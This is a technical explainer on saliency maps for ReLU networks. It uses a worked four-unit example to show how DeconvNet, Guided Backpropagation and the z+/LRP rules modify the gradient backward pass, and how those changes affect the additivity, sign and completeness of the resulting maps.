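# Saliency methods that modify backpropagation in ReLU networks, and what they have in common

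## ReLU networks, gradients and saliency maps

A saliency map is an image in which each pixel's brightness or colour shows how important that pixel is to a neural network's output. Researchers use these maps to check what an image classifier relies on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a fault that a good map should reveal.

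One family of methods computes a saliency map by sending a signal backward through the network, from the output to the pixels. The ordinary signal is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Several well-known methods change the rules for passing the signal backward, and their maps usually look much cleaner. Researchers have disputed for years whether these maps still describe the network's decision. Following that dispute requires understanding how the ordinary gradient is computed and where a modified rule can depart from it.

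### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the network classifies images. In the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, each unit applies a nonlinear function to its sum to produce its activation. The most common such function in image classifiers has long been the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which leaves the sum z unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A unit is called active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise.

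The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class and no ReLU. Its outputs, called logits, are scores for the classes, which the softmax then turns into probabilities. The input image is a list of numbers, with one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel in colour.

Each layer's weights form a matrix with one row per unit, so one matrix multiplication computes all of the layer's weighted sums. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, which is equivalent to multiplying by a large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. The matrix descriptions below therefore also apply to convolutional networks.

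### A network small enough to work by hand

Our example is a network with two inputs, four hidden ReLU units, two classes and no biases. It is small enough to work through by hand, but different backward rules still give different maps. The input is (2, 1).

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Weighted sum | Activation | Weight to class A | Weight to class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
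| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The logit for class A is 3·1 + 1·2 + 0·3 + 1·(−1) = 4. For class B it is 3·2 + 1·(−1) + 0·0 + 1·1 = 6, so the network predicts B. Unit 3 is inactive at this input but has the largest weight to class A, which will matter for some of the modified rules.

### How the gradient travels back

The gradient of a logit contains one number per input, the rate at which the logit changes when only that input changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, one layer at a time, starting from the output. It gives each unit a number called the backward signal. Under the ordinary rule, this is the derivative of the logit with respect to that unit.

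The backward pass starts with a 1 at the logit to be explained and a 0 at every other logit. At a layer of weights, the signal at each lower unit is the sum of the signals at the units above it, each multiplied by the connecting weight. This is multiplication by the transpose of the weight matrix (the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged). The ReLU function max(z, 0) has slope 1 where z is positive and slope 0 where z is negative, so the signal passes back unchanged in the first case and stops in the second. The slope is undefined at z = 0, where the usual convention is to treat the unit as inactive.

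This factor of 1 or 0 is the forward mask. It depends only on whether the image made the unit active in the forward pass, not on the backward signal. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) calls it the gradient mask. "Gradient masking" also names an unrelated effect, in which a defence against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) hides useful gradients from an attacker without making the network much more robust.

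Put together, the steps give a product in which weight matrices and masks alternate. For a network of L layers with no ReLU on the last one, the gradient of the logit f for class k is

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^{T} M_1 \, W_2^{T} M_2 \cdots W_{L-1}^{T} M_{L-1} \, W_L^{T} v_k .$$

Here W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices, each M is a diagonal matrix of one layer's forward masks, and v_k is a column vector with a 1 at class k and zeros elsewhere. The backward pass evaluates the formula from right to left.

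In the small network, the signal for class A arrives at the hidden units as the weights to that class, (1, 2, 3, −1). The forward mask is (1, 1, 0, 1), because only unit 3 is inactive, and it turns the signal into (1, 2, 0, −1). The incoming weights then carry it to the inputs:

- first input: 1·1 + 2·1 + 0·(−1) + (−1)·0 = 3
- second input: 1·1 + 2·(−1) + 0·1 + (−1)·1 = −2

The gradient for class A is (3, −2). For class B, the signal at the hidden units is (2, −1, 0, 1). The mask leaves it unchanged, and the same two sums give a gradient of (1, 4).

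These numbers are exact throughout a region of inputs. As long as the first input is larger than the second and both are positive, the same three units are active and logit A equals three times the first input minus twice the second. If the second input exceeds the first, unit 2 switches off, unit 3 switches on, and the gradient for A changes to (−2, 3). Every ReLU network is linear within each such region, and its gradient changes abruptly at the borders.

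### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a saliency map for image classifiers. They argued that if a class score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is far from linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient therefore changes the score a lot.

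Their map takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. In the small network this gives (3, 2) for class A and (1, 4) for class B. Because the signs are lost, the second input scores two-thirds as high as the first for class A, even though it lowers logit A. This is reasonable as a measure of influence in either direction, but it misleads readers who take a bright pixel to be evidence for the class.

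When Simonyan and colleagues generated images to maximise a class, they used the logit rather than the probability because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. The choice also matters for gradient maps. In the small network, the softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.12 and class B about 0.88. Because the two probabilities must add up to one, their gradients are opposite, roughly (0.21, −0.63) for A and (−0.21, 0.63) for B. In absolute value, the maps for A and B would therefore be identical, whereas the logits give the two classes different maps.

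### Gradient × input

Another quantity used throughout this literature is gradient × input, the gradient at each input feature multiplied by that feature's value. For class A it is (3·2, −2·1) = (6, −2), and for class B it is (1·2, 4·1) = (2, 4).

The entries for A add up to 4 and those for B to 6, which are the two logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that this holds for every ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every weighted sum by the same number. No unit switches on or off, and the logit grows by the same factor: the input (4, 2) gives logits of 8 and 12. In symbols, f(cx) = c·f(x) for any positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c, and then setting c to 1, gives

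$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x).$$

The matrix form also shows that multiplying the gradient by the input recomputes the logit. With the masks held at their values for this image, the forward pass is the same chain of matrices as the gradient, in the opposite order.

Biases break the equality. If unit 4 had a bias of 1, its activation would be 2 and logit A would drop to 3, but the mask and the gradient would not change, so gradient × input would still sum to 4. The missing −1 is the bias times the derivative of the logit with respect to that bias. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding such a term for every bias makes the total equal the logit exactly. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) contains the same decomposition and the observation that the bias term is constant within each linear region. The gap can be considerable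 in real classifiers. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations by running averages, adds further, implicit biases, which Srinivas and Fleuret found in 2019 were often much larger than the explicit ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "completeness" to mean that the scores add up to the output minus the output at some reference input. For a network without biases, gradient × input is complete with an all-zero input as the reference. The plain gradient is not complete, because its entries for class A add up to 1. Completeness is a weak constraint. Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many maps satisfy it, because there are as many unknown scores as input features and only one output to match. For example, the scores (1, 3) for class A would also be complete, even though they have no basis in the network.

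The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, while gradient × input measures something closer to each input's contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no saliency map can both account for the whole output and depend only on the linear region containing the input. This is because, with D inputs, the function in each region has D weights and a bias, but a saliency map has only D numbers.

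Reading gradient × input as a contribution is also only approximate. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for the whole input in a network without biases, but it can be far off for a single feature. Gradient × input gives the first input a contribution of 6 to logit A, so setting that input to zero should take the logit from 4 to −2. The logit at (0, 1) is actually 3, because unit 2 switches off and unit 3 switches on as the first input goes to zero.

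Shrikumar and colleagues raised the same difficulty as an objection to gradients in general, because an inactive ReLU has zero slope but can still carry information. Their example was a tiny network whose output is 0.5 at a reference input of zeros and 0.1 at the input (−1, −1). At (−1, −1), the ReLU between the inputs and the output is inactive, so the gradient is zero for both inputs and gradient × input attributes none of the drop to either. They proposed a method that compares activations with those at the reference input. They still thought that multiplying by the input made gradient maps look substantially better. Their evidence was a set of example images, and whether a map looks better is a separate question from whether it explains the network better.

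### Why researchers looked for something else

Most of the later methods were developed because gradient maps of image classifiers look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found this noise in the gradient maps of VGG-16, a standard convolutional classifier. They also found that the maps changed greatly when they chose a different class to explain, so the noisy maps carried information about the class.

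Gradient maps also carry some information about location. In a 2013 object-localisation contest, Simonyan and colleagues used them to start a colour-based segmentation and drew boxes around the result. They had trained their network only on class labels, not boxes. With five guesses allowed per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winning entry. That is a respectable result given how hard the maps are for a person to read, though it is partly due to the segmentation step.

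Newer work has not eliminated the noise. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still warns students about it. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) ask whether it is noise or a true picture of how sharply ReLU networks respond to single pixels. The noise also depends on how the network is trained. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) includes gradient maps of ResNet50, another standard classifier, that are noisy after ordinary training and sparse after training on adversarial examples.

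Retraining doesn't help explain an existing network, so researchers changed the backward pass instead. The term "modified backpropagation" refers to any rule for the backward signal that departs from the chain rule. Some of these rules use additional or different masks at the ReLU units, as DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation do. Others apply weight filters, and still others threshold the signal.

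## Masks at the ReLU: DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation use the same weights as the ordinary backward pass and differ from it only at the ReLU units. In the ordinary backward pass, each ReLU unit multiplies the backward signal by its forward mask. DeconvNet instead multiplies the signal by a backward mask, which is 1 if the signal arriving from above is positive and 0 otherwise. Guided Backpropagation multiplies the signal by both masks.

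Unlike the forward mask, the backward mask depends on the signal, which starts from the logit of one class, so it can differ between classes. For class A in the small network, the two masks remove different units:

| Hidden unit | Arriving signal | Forward mask | Backward mask | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
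| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns show the signal that leaves each unit on its way down to the inputs.

### DeconvNet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image triggered a given hidden unit. Their method keeps that unit's activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the layers below in reverse. At each layer it undoes the pooling, replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies by the transposed weights. Engineers often call this last step "deconvolution", hence the name DeconvNet, but it is the same multiplication used to compute the gradient.

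Zeiler and Fergus removed negative values because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. This argument is about reconstructing a layer's activations, and it does not show that the result measures how much each pixel influences the output.

Simonyan and colleagues compared the method with the gradient layer by layer and found that the two differ only at the ReLU. They concluded that DeconvNet is roughly a gradient computation. In the small network, however, the difference at the ReLU is enough to reverse the picture. The incoming weights carry DeconvNet's signal (1, 2, 3, 0) to the inputs:

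- first input: 1·1 + 2·1 + 3·(−1) = 0
- second input: 1·1 + 2·(−1) + 3·1 = 2

The map for class A is (0, 2), whereas the gradient is (3, −2). Unit 3 causes most of the difference. It is inactive and adds nothing to the logit, but its large weight to class A sends a signal of 3 back through it, which subtracts 3 from the map's first entry and adds 3 to its second.

Zeiler and Fergus had some evidence that their visualisations were informative. They slid a grey square over test images and found that a feature map's activity dropped when the square covered the structure shown in its visualisation. They also used the visualisations to find faults in the first two layers of an earlier classifier, and correcting these improved its accuracy. The occlusion test, which they illustrated with three images, supports the claim that the visualisations highlight structure in the right place, but it does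 not separate the effect of the backward mask from that of the pooling step.

### What the pooling switches contribute

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. To reverse it, DeconvNet records the position of each maximum in what Zeiler and Fergus call a switch, and sends the signal back to that position. The gradient also goes only to that position, because a small change to any other unit in the neighbourhood would not affect the output.

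DeconvNet's backward mask uses no information from the forward pass, so the image affects the map only through the pooling switches. In a network without pooling, the map for a given logit is therefore the same for every image. In the small network, it is (0, 2) at both (2, 1) and (1, 2), even though different units are active at the two inputs. Guided Backpropagation gives (3, −1) at the first input and (−2, 4) at the second.

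Nie and colleagues explain how switches can stand in for the missing forward mask. Pooling usually follows a ReLU, so no activation is negative, and an inactive unit can be the maximum only if no unit in its neighbourhood is active. Most of the signal therefore goes to active units. Suppose the small network pooled units 2 and 3 and gave the pooled value a weight of 2 for class A. The logit would still be 4, but the switch would send the signal of 2 to unit 2 and none to unit 3. DeconvNet would then give (3, −1), the same map as Guided Backpropagation.

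The substitution is exact here because units 2 and 3 have opposite incoming weights, so one of them is active whenever the other is not. In real networks, all the units in a neighbourhood can be inactive, and the signal then passes through a unit where a forward mask would have blocked it. Nie and colleagues suggest that such mismatches might explain the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps.

### Guided Backpropagation

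The dependence on switches became a practical problem when Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built image classifiers without max-pooling in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). For these networks, DeconvNet gave usable pictures for the lowest layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher ones. They attributed this to the variety of patterns that can activate a higher unit. No single picture represents all of them, so a visualisation has to be based on a particular image.

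Their solution was to block the signal at a ReLU unit if the unit was inactive in the forward pass or if the arriving signal is negative. In the small network, only units 1 and 2 meet both conditions for class A, with signals of 1 and 2. The map is

- first input: 1·1 + 2·1 = 3
- second input: 1·1 + 2·(−1) = −1

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to stop negative signals because these correspond to units that lower the activation being visualised. This holds in the last hidden layer, where the arriving signal still equals the derivative. In earlier layers, the signal has already lost its negative parts, so its sign can differ from the derivative's.

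"Striving for Simplicity" compared the methods by adding max-pooling to a trained network to obtain switches. Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, the paper also tested a network trained with max-pooling from the start. Guided Backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. These comparisons were made by looking at example images, so they assess how clear the maps are but don't establish whether the maps describe the network's decision.

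Implementations differ in which ReLUs use the modified rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests both methods with the rule applied at every ReLU and with it applied only at ReLUs in convolutional layers. Two maps labelled "Guided Backpropagation" can therefore differ for the same network and image.

### Why negative values remain

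The map (3, −1) contains a negative number even though no negative signal passed a ReLU. After the last ReLU on the backward pass, the signal is multiplied by the first layer's weights, which can be negative. Unit 2 sends a signal of 2 through a weight of −1, which contributes −2 to the second input. Unit 1 contributes 1, so the total is −1. The input has no ReLU, so nothing removes the negative value. Negative sums also arise between hidden layers, but the next backward mask sets them to zero.

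A negative pixel in a Guided Backpropagation map therefore reflects only part of the evidence against a class. The gradient at the second input is −2, and half of it comes from unit 4, which the second input activates and which lowers logit A. The backward mask deletes this half. As a result, multiplying the map by the input gives 6 and −1, which add up to 5, although the logit is 4.

### Two functions for three rules

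Nie and colleagues put the gradient, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation into one formula. Let R be the backward signal arriving at a ReLU unit, y the unit's weighted sum in the forward pass, and T the signal that leaves the unit on the way down. Then

$$T = h(R)\, g'(y).$$

The function h acts on the backward signal. If h is the ReLU, it removes negative signals, which is the same as multiplying by the backward mask. If h(R) = R, every signal passes unchanged. The function g stands for the forward pass, and only its slope g′ enters the formula. If g is the ReLU, the slope is the forward mask. If g(y) = y, the slope is always 1, so the backward pass treats every unit as active.

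| Rule | h | g | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | identity | ReLU | (3, −2) | (1, 4) |
| DeconvNet | ReLU | identity | (0, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Guided Backpropagation | ReLU | ReLU | (3, −1) | (2, 3) |
| No mask | identity | identity | (0, 1) | (1, 4) |

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation give the same result for class B because the only inactive unit has a weight of zero to that class. The row without any mask is the remaining combination of the two functions, and it simply multiplies by each transposed weight matrix in turn.

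In a network without ReLUs there is nothing to mask, so all these rules give the gradient. Nie and colleagues used this to criticise a common view that a saliency map shows the weights of a linear model that approximates the network. A linear model has no ReLUs, so this view cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps look so different from gradient maps. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the two methods partly reconstructing the input image.

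### The earlier generalisation

*Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) had already included the same four treatments of the ReLU in a broader scheme. It describes a backward pass as a reversed network in which each layer may use information saved from the forward pass. This information is the forward mask for a ReLU layer and the switches for a max-pooling layer. A layer of weights has none, since multiplying by the transposed matrix requires only the weights.

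Mahendran and Vedaldi combined the four ReLU treatments with two ways of reversing max-pooling, which either follow the switches or place the signal at the centre of each neighbourhood. The eight resulting methods include the gradient, which they call SaliNet, and DeconvNet. A third, DeSaliNet, uses both masks and the switches. Arras and colleagues describe it as a reinvention of Guided Backpropagation, and Mahendran and Vedaldi also noted the similarity.

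Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the eight variants by eye and found that sharpness depended mainly on the backward mask. Object edges appeared only when the reversed network included this mask. The forward mask mattered less, and the switches least. In their example, the image made with both masks but no switches was arguably crisper than DeconvNet's, which used switches.

This ranking applies only to sharpness. They also trained networks to reconstruct an image from a classifier's output together with the saved information, and the reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the forward masks alone. An ingredient can thus carry a lot of information about the image without making the map much sharper.

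Sharper maps also did not locate objects better. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to start a colour-based segmentation of 4,276 images and compared the results with hand-marked object outlines. They scored each result by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover. With the classifier AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1%, DeSaliNet 55.6% and DeconvNet 48.3%. A fixed blurred spot, the same for every image, scored 46.3%, so the segmentation step and the usual position of objects account for much of each result. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that the segmentation algorithm works better with diffuse maps, because a map concentrated on edges can leave holes inside the object.

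### Adding two classes together

The "linearity" requirement in the review by Wang and colleagues gives a simple test of these rules. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attribution scores should be the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, if the output to explain is the sum of logits A and B, its weights from the four hidden units are the weights to A plus the weights to B, or (3, 1, 3, 0).

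For the sum of logits A and B, Guided Backpropagation blocks the signal at unit 3, which is inactive, and passes back (3, 1, 0, 0), which gives a map of (4, 2). Its separate maps are (3, −1) for A and (2, 3) for B, which add up to (5, 2), so its maps are not additive. DeconvNet's maps are not additive either, since its map for the sum of the logits is (1, 5) and its separate maps add up to (2, 5). The gradient is additive, because (3, −2) for A and (1, 4) for B add up to (4, 2), the gradient of A plus B.

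Unit 2 shows what goes wrong. It receives a signal of 2 for class A and −1 for class B. When the classes are explained separately, the backward mask keeps the 2 and deletes the −1. When they are explained together, the two cancel to 1 before reaching the mask, and only 1 passes. In general,

$$\max(a,0) + \max(b,0) \neq \max(a+b,0)$$

when a and b have opposite signs. A backward mask makes the backward pass nonlinear because the mask itself changes with the signal. The forward mask has no such effect. Once the image is fixed, each forward mask is a constant 0 or 1, so, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, reversing a layer by ordinary backpropagation is linear in the backward signal even if the layer itself is nonlinear in its input.

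Under all the rules, multiplying a logit by a positive number multiplies its map by the same number, because the signs of the backpropagated signals do not change. The modified rules do not preserve subtraction, however, which matters for the common question of why a classifier prefers one class to another. The Guided Backpropagation map for logit A minus logit B is (3, −3), but subtracting the map for B from the map for A gives (1, −4). For the gradient, both calculations give (2, −6).

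### Evidence against a class

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, a reference-based alternative to the gradient. The paper argues that DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation can miss inputs that lower the output, because they discard negative signals. For example, a network with one positive input x and an output of −max(x, 0) has a gradient of −1, because raising x lowers the output. The signal arriving at the ReLU is also −1, so both methods block it and assign zero to x.

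In the DeepLIFT paper's example, two inputs feed a hidden unit h = max(1 − i₁ − i₂, 0), and the output is y = 1 − h. The hidden unit lowers the output, so the backward signal arriving at it is −1. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both block that negative signal, so they assign zero to both inputs. At the inputs (0.2, 0.3), the gradient is (1, 1).

These inputs raise y, because they lower h and h lowers y. The backward mask therefore hides evidence against a class, and also evidence for it when the path to the output contains two negative steps. Shrikumar and colleagues built the example mainly to illustrate their older objection to gradients. Once the inputs add up to more than 1, h is inactive and the gradient is also zero.

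Another small network in their paper produces a misleading map instead of an empty one. Its output is i₁ − max(i₁ − i₂, 0), the smaller of the two inputs. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and only small changes to the second input affect it, so the gradient is (0, 1). Both modified rules delete the negative signal at the ReLU and keep only the direct path from the first input, which gives (1, 0). They give the same map when the first input is the smaller one, so the second input's attribution is always zero.

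Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet can also get the sign wrong. Suppose a positive input x feeds two identical ReLU units, with weights of 1 and −2 to the output. The output is −x, as in the single-unit example, and the gradient is −1. Both methods keep the signal of 1, delete the −2, and assign +1 to an input that only lowers the output. In the single-unit network, which computes the same function, they give the input a score of 0. The two methods therefore violate "implementation invariance", the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical scores. Wang and colleagues list this among the properties a good attribution method should have, and the gradient satisfies it.

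Explaining the negative of a logit can recover some of the missing evidence. For −A in the small network, only the signal from unit 4 passes both masks, and Guided Backpropagation gives (0, 1). This shows that the second input works against class A through unit 4. Subtracting this map from the map for A gives (3, −2), which is the gradient. The recovery is exact because this network has a single hidden layer. With more layers, each of the two backward passes discards signals that would have combined with others closer to the input, so the difference need not equal the gradient.

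In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues also tested how well saliency methods distinguish between classes of handwritten digits. For each image, they subtracted each pixel's score for a target digit from its score for the true digit. They then erased up to 20% of the pixels, starting with the largest positive differences, and measured how far the classifier moved towards the target. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and they suggested that discarding negative gradients might be why. The test did not isolate that cause. Subtracting two maps also puts Guided Backpropagation at a disadvantage, because the result is not the map it would produce for the difference between the classes. In 2024, Wang and colleagues still considered the inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback of both DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation.

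## Filtering by the sign of the weights: the z+ rule and its relatives

The z+ rule drops the negative weights, whereas DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation set negative signals to zero at the ReLU units and then multiply by all the weights. The z+ rule belongs to a group of methods that treat the logit as a fixed amount and divide it among the units of each layer in turn, until every pixel has a share.

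### Relevance and its conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call a unit's share of the logit its relevance. Their framework, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), gives the explained logit a relevance equal to its own value and every other logit a relevance of zero. Each unit then passes all its relevance to the units that feed it, and a lower unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer:

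$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \cdots = \sum_j R_j^{(L-1)} = f(x).$$

From here on, R stands for relevance, and its superscript gives the layer, with 0 for the input. Conservation extends the completeness requirement from the input to every layer.

Many rules conserve relevance, but Bach and colleagues show that some are poor. One of their examples divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Every input then gets relevance with the same sign as the score, even if its term has the opposite sign. They consider this unrealistic for many classification problems.

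Their basic rule keeps the signs. In the forward pass, a unit i with activation a_i contributes a_i·w_ij to the weighted sum of unit j, where w_ij is the weight from i to j. The rule hands relevance back in the same proportions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\, R_j .$$

In the small network, the logit for class A has a relevance of 4. The hidden units contribute 3, 2, 0 and −1 to it, and because these add up to 4, they are also the units' relevances. The next step divides them between the inputs:

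- Unit 1 receives contributions of 2 and 1, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1.
- Unit 2 receives 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 4 and −2.
- Unit 4 receives 0 and 1, so its relevance of −1 goes entirely to the second input.

The map is (6, −2), the same as gradient × input. Unit 2's shares are 200% and −100% because its contributions partly cancel. When they cancel almost completely, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. A variant called the ε rule therefore adds a small number of the same sign to the denominator.

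### Why the basic rule gives gradient × input

The match holds for every ReLU network without biases. *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) contains this result. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) work down from the logit to prove a more general version in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

Let g_j be the derivative of the logit with respect to unit j's activation. The claim is that R_j = a_j·g_j in every layer. It holds at the top, where the relevance is the logit itself and g is 1. Suppose it holds in some layer. Without biases, the denominator of the basic rule is unit j's weighted sum z_j, so one layer further down

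$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, g_j .$$

For a ReLU unit, the activation equals the weighted sum if the unit is active and zero if it is not, so the ratio a_j/z_j is the forward mask. (The logit has no ReLU, so its ratio is 1.) The last sum is therefore an ordinary backpropagation step and equals g_i, which gives R_i = a_i·g_i. At the input, the activation is the pixel's value, so the relevance is that value times the gradient at the pixel.

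With biases, the equality still holds if the denominator includes the bias, but some relevance then goes to the bias instead of the pixels. In the earlier example with a bias of 1 at unit 4, the bias receives the −1 that gradient × input leaves out.

For other activation functions, Ancona and colleagues show that the ratio of a unit's output to its weighted sum replaces the slope. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its weighted sum is zero, so the ratio grows without limit as the sum approaches zero. In their 2017 tests, the ε rule failed to give meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

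### The z+ rule and the αβ rule

The z+ rule shares out relevance in proportion to the positive contributions only. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so these are the contributions through positive weights. With w⁺ = max(w, 0),

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^{+}}\, R_j .$$

For class A, the logit is 4, and only units 1 and 2 contribute positively to it. Their contributions are 3 and 2, so they receive three-fifths and two-fifths of the logit, or 2.4 and 1.6. Unit 1 passes 1.6 to the first input and 0.8 to the second. Unit 2 passes all 1.6 to the first input, because its weight on the second input is negative. The resulting map is (3.2, 0.8), which adds up to the logit. The map for class B is about (3.43, 2.57), which adds up to 6.

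When the logit is positive, no entry of the map can be negative, so the second input looks like mild evidence for class A even though raising it lowers the logit. Bach and colleagues had objected to the same property in their example with absolute sizes.

LRP reaches the z+ rule as one setting of a more general rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. With [u]⁺ = max(u, 0) and [u]⁻ = max(−u, 0), the αβ rule is

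$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^{+}}{\sum_h [a_h w_{hj}]^{+}} - \beta\, \frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^{-}}{\sum_h [a_h w_{hj}]^{-}} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 includes negative contributions too. For class A, this setting gives the hidden units relevances of 4.8, 3.2, 0 and −4, which still add up to 4.

Conservation fails one layer further down. Units 1 and 4 have no negative contributions to offset the factor of 2, so they pass on twice their relevance. The map is (12.8, −8), which sums to 4.8. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which represents the αβ family as a two-player game, adds a small stabiliser to both denominators. This makes the missing negative term zero instead of undefined, but it does not restore conservation. The condition α − β = 1 thus conserves relevance only at units that receive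 contributions of both signs, as units with many inputs usually do.

Users of LRP had to choose α and β by trial. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for the image classifier CaffeNet. The same values tended to give overly sparse maps for the classifier GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance for handwritten digits.

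### A random walk through the positive weights

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) arrive at the z+ rule from a model of visual attention. They wanted to locate objects using classifiers trained only on image labels. Their method, Excitation Backpropagation, defines a random walk that starts at the logit. At each step, the walk moves to one of the units feeding the current one, with a probability proportional to that unit's positive contribution. The map shows how likely the walk is to pass through each unit.

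From logit A, the walk goes to unit 1 with probability 3/5 and to unit 2 with probability 2/5. It continues to the first input with probability 2/3 from unit 1 and with probability 1 from unit 2. It therefore ends at the first input with probability 3/5 · 2/3 + 2/5 = 0.8 and at the second with probability 0.2. Multiplying these probabilities by the logit gives (3.2, 0.8) again.

Zhang and colleagues assume that activations are never negative and that a high activation means the unit has detected its feature. A unit with a negative weight can then only inhibit the unit above it, so they exclude it from the walk. This reasoning considers only one step at a time, so the walk, like a backward mask, misses evidence that passes through two negative weights.

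They also propose a contrastive map, because their map for "elephant" in a picture with a zebra did not suppress the zebra. They add an imaginary "not elephant" output, which has the elephant logit's incoming weights with their signs flipped. They then subtract its map from the original and keep the positive part. In the small network, the map for "not A" passes only through unit 4 to the second input, so it is (0, 1). Subtracting it from the original map gives (0.8, 0.2) − (0, 1) = (0.8, −0.8), and keeping the positive part leaves only the first input.

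Maps from the two methods can still differ because the methods handle the first layer differently. Pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, so Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer and sum over its channels. Montavon and colleagues continue to the pixels with a separate rule that uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values.

### The fractional mask

A unit's relevance already includes its activation, so it is not directly comparable with the gradient. Dividing by the activation removes this difference, as in the proof for the basic rule. Let s_i = R_i/a_i be the backward signal at unit i. Substituting R_j = a_j·s_j into the z+ rule and dividing both sides by a_i gives

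$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}^{+}\, m_j\, s_j, \qquad m_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^{+}} .$$

This is backpropagation through the positive weights only, with a fraction m_j in place of the 0/1 forward mask. The fraction is the unit's activation divided by its total positive input. (For an inactive unit, R_i/a_i is 0/0, but the formula still defines a signal, and the unit's mask of 0 blocks it.)

| Hidden unit | Activation | Total positive input | Forward mask | Fraction |
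|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

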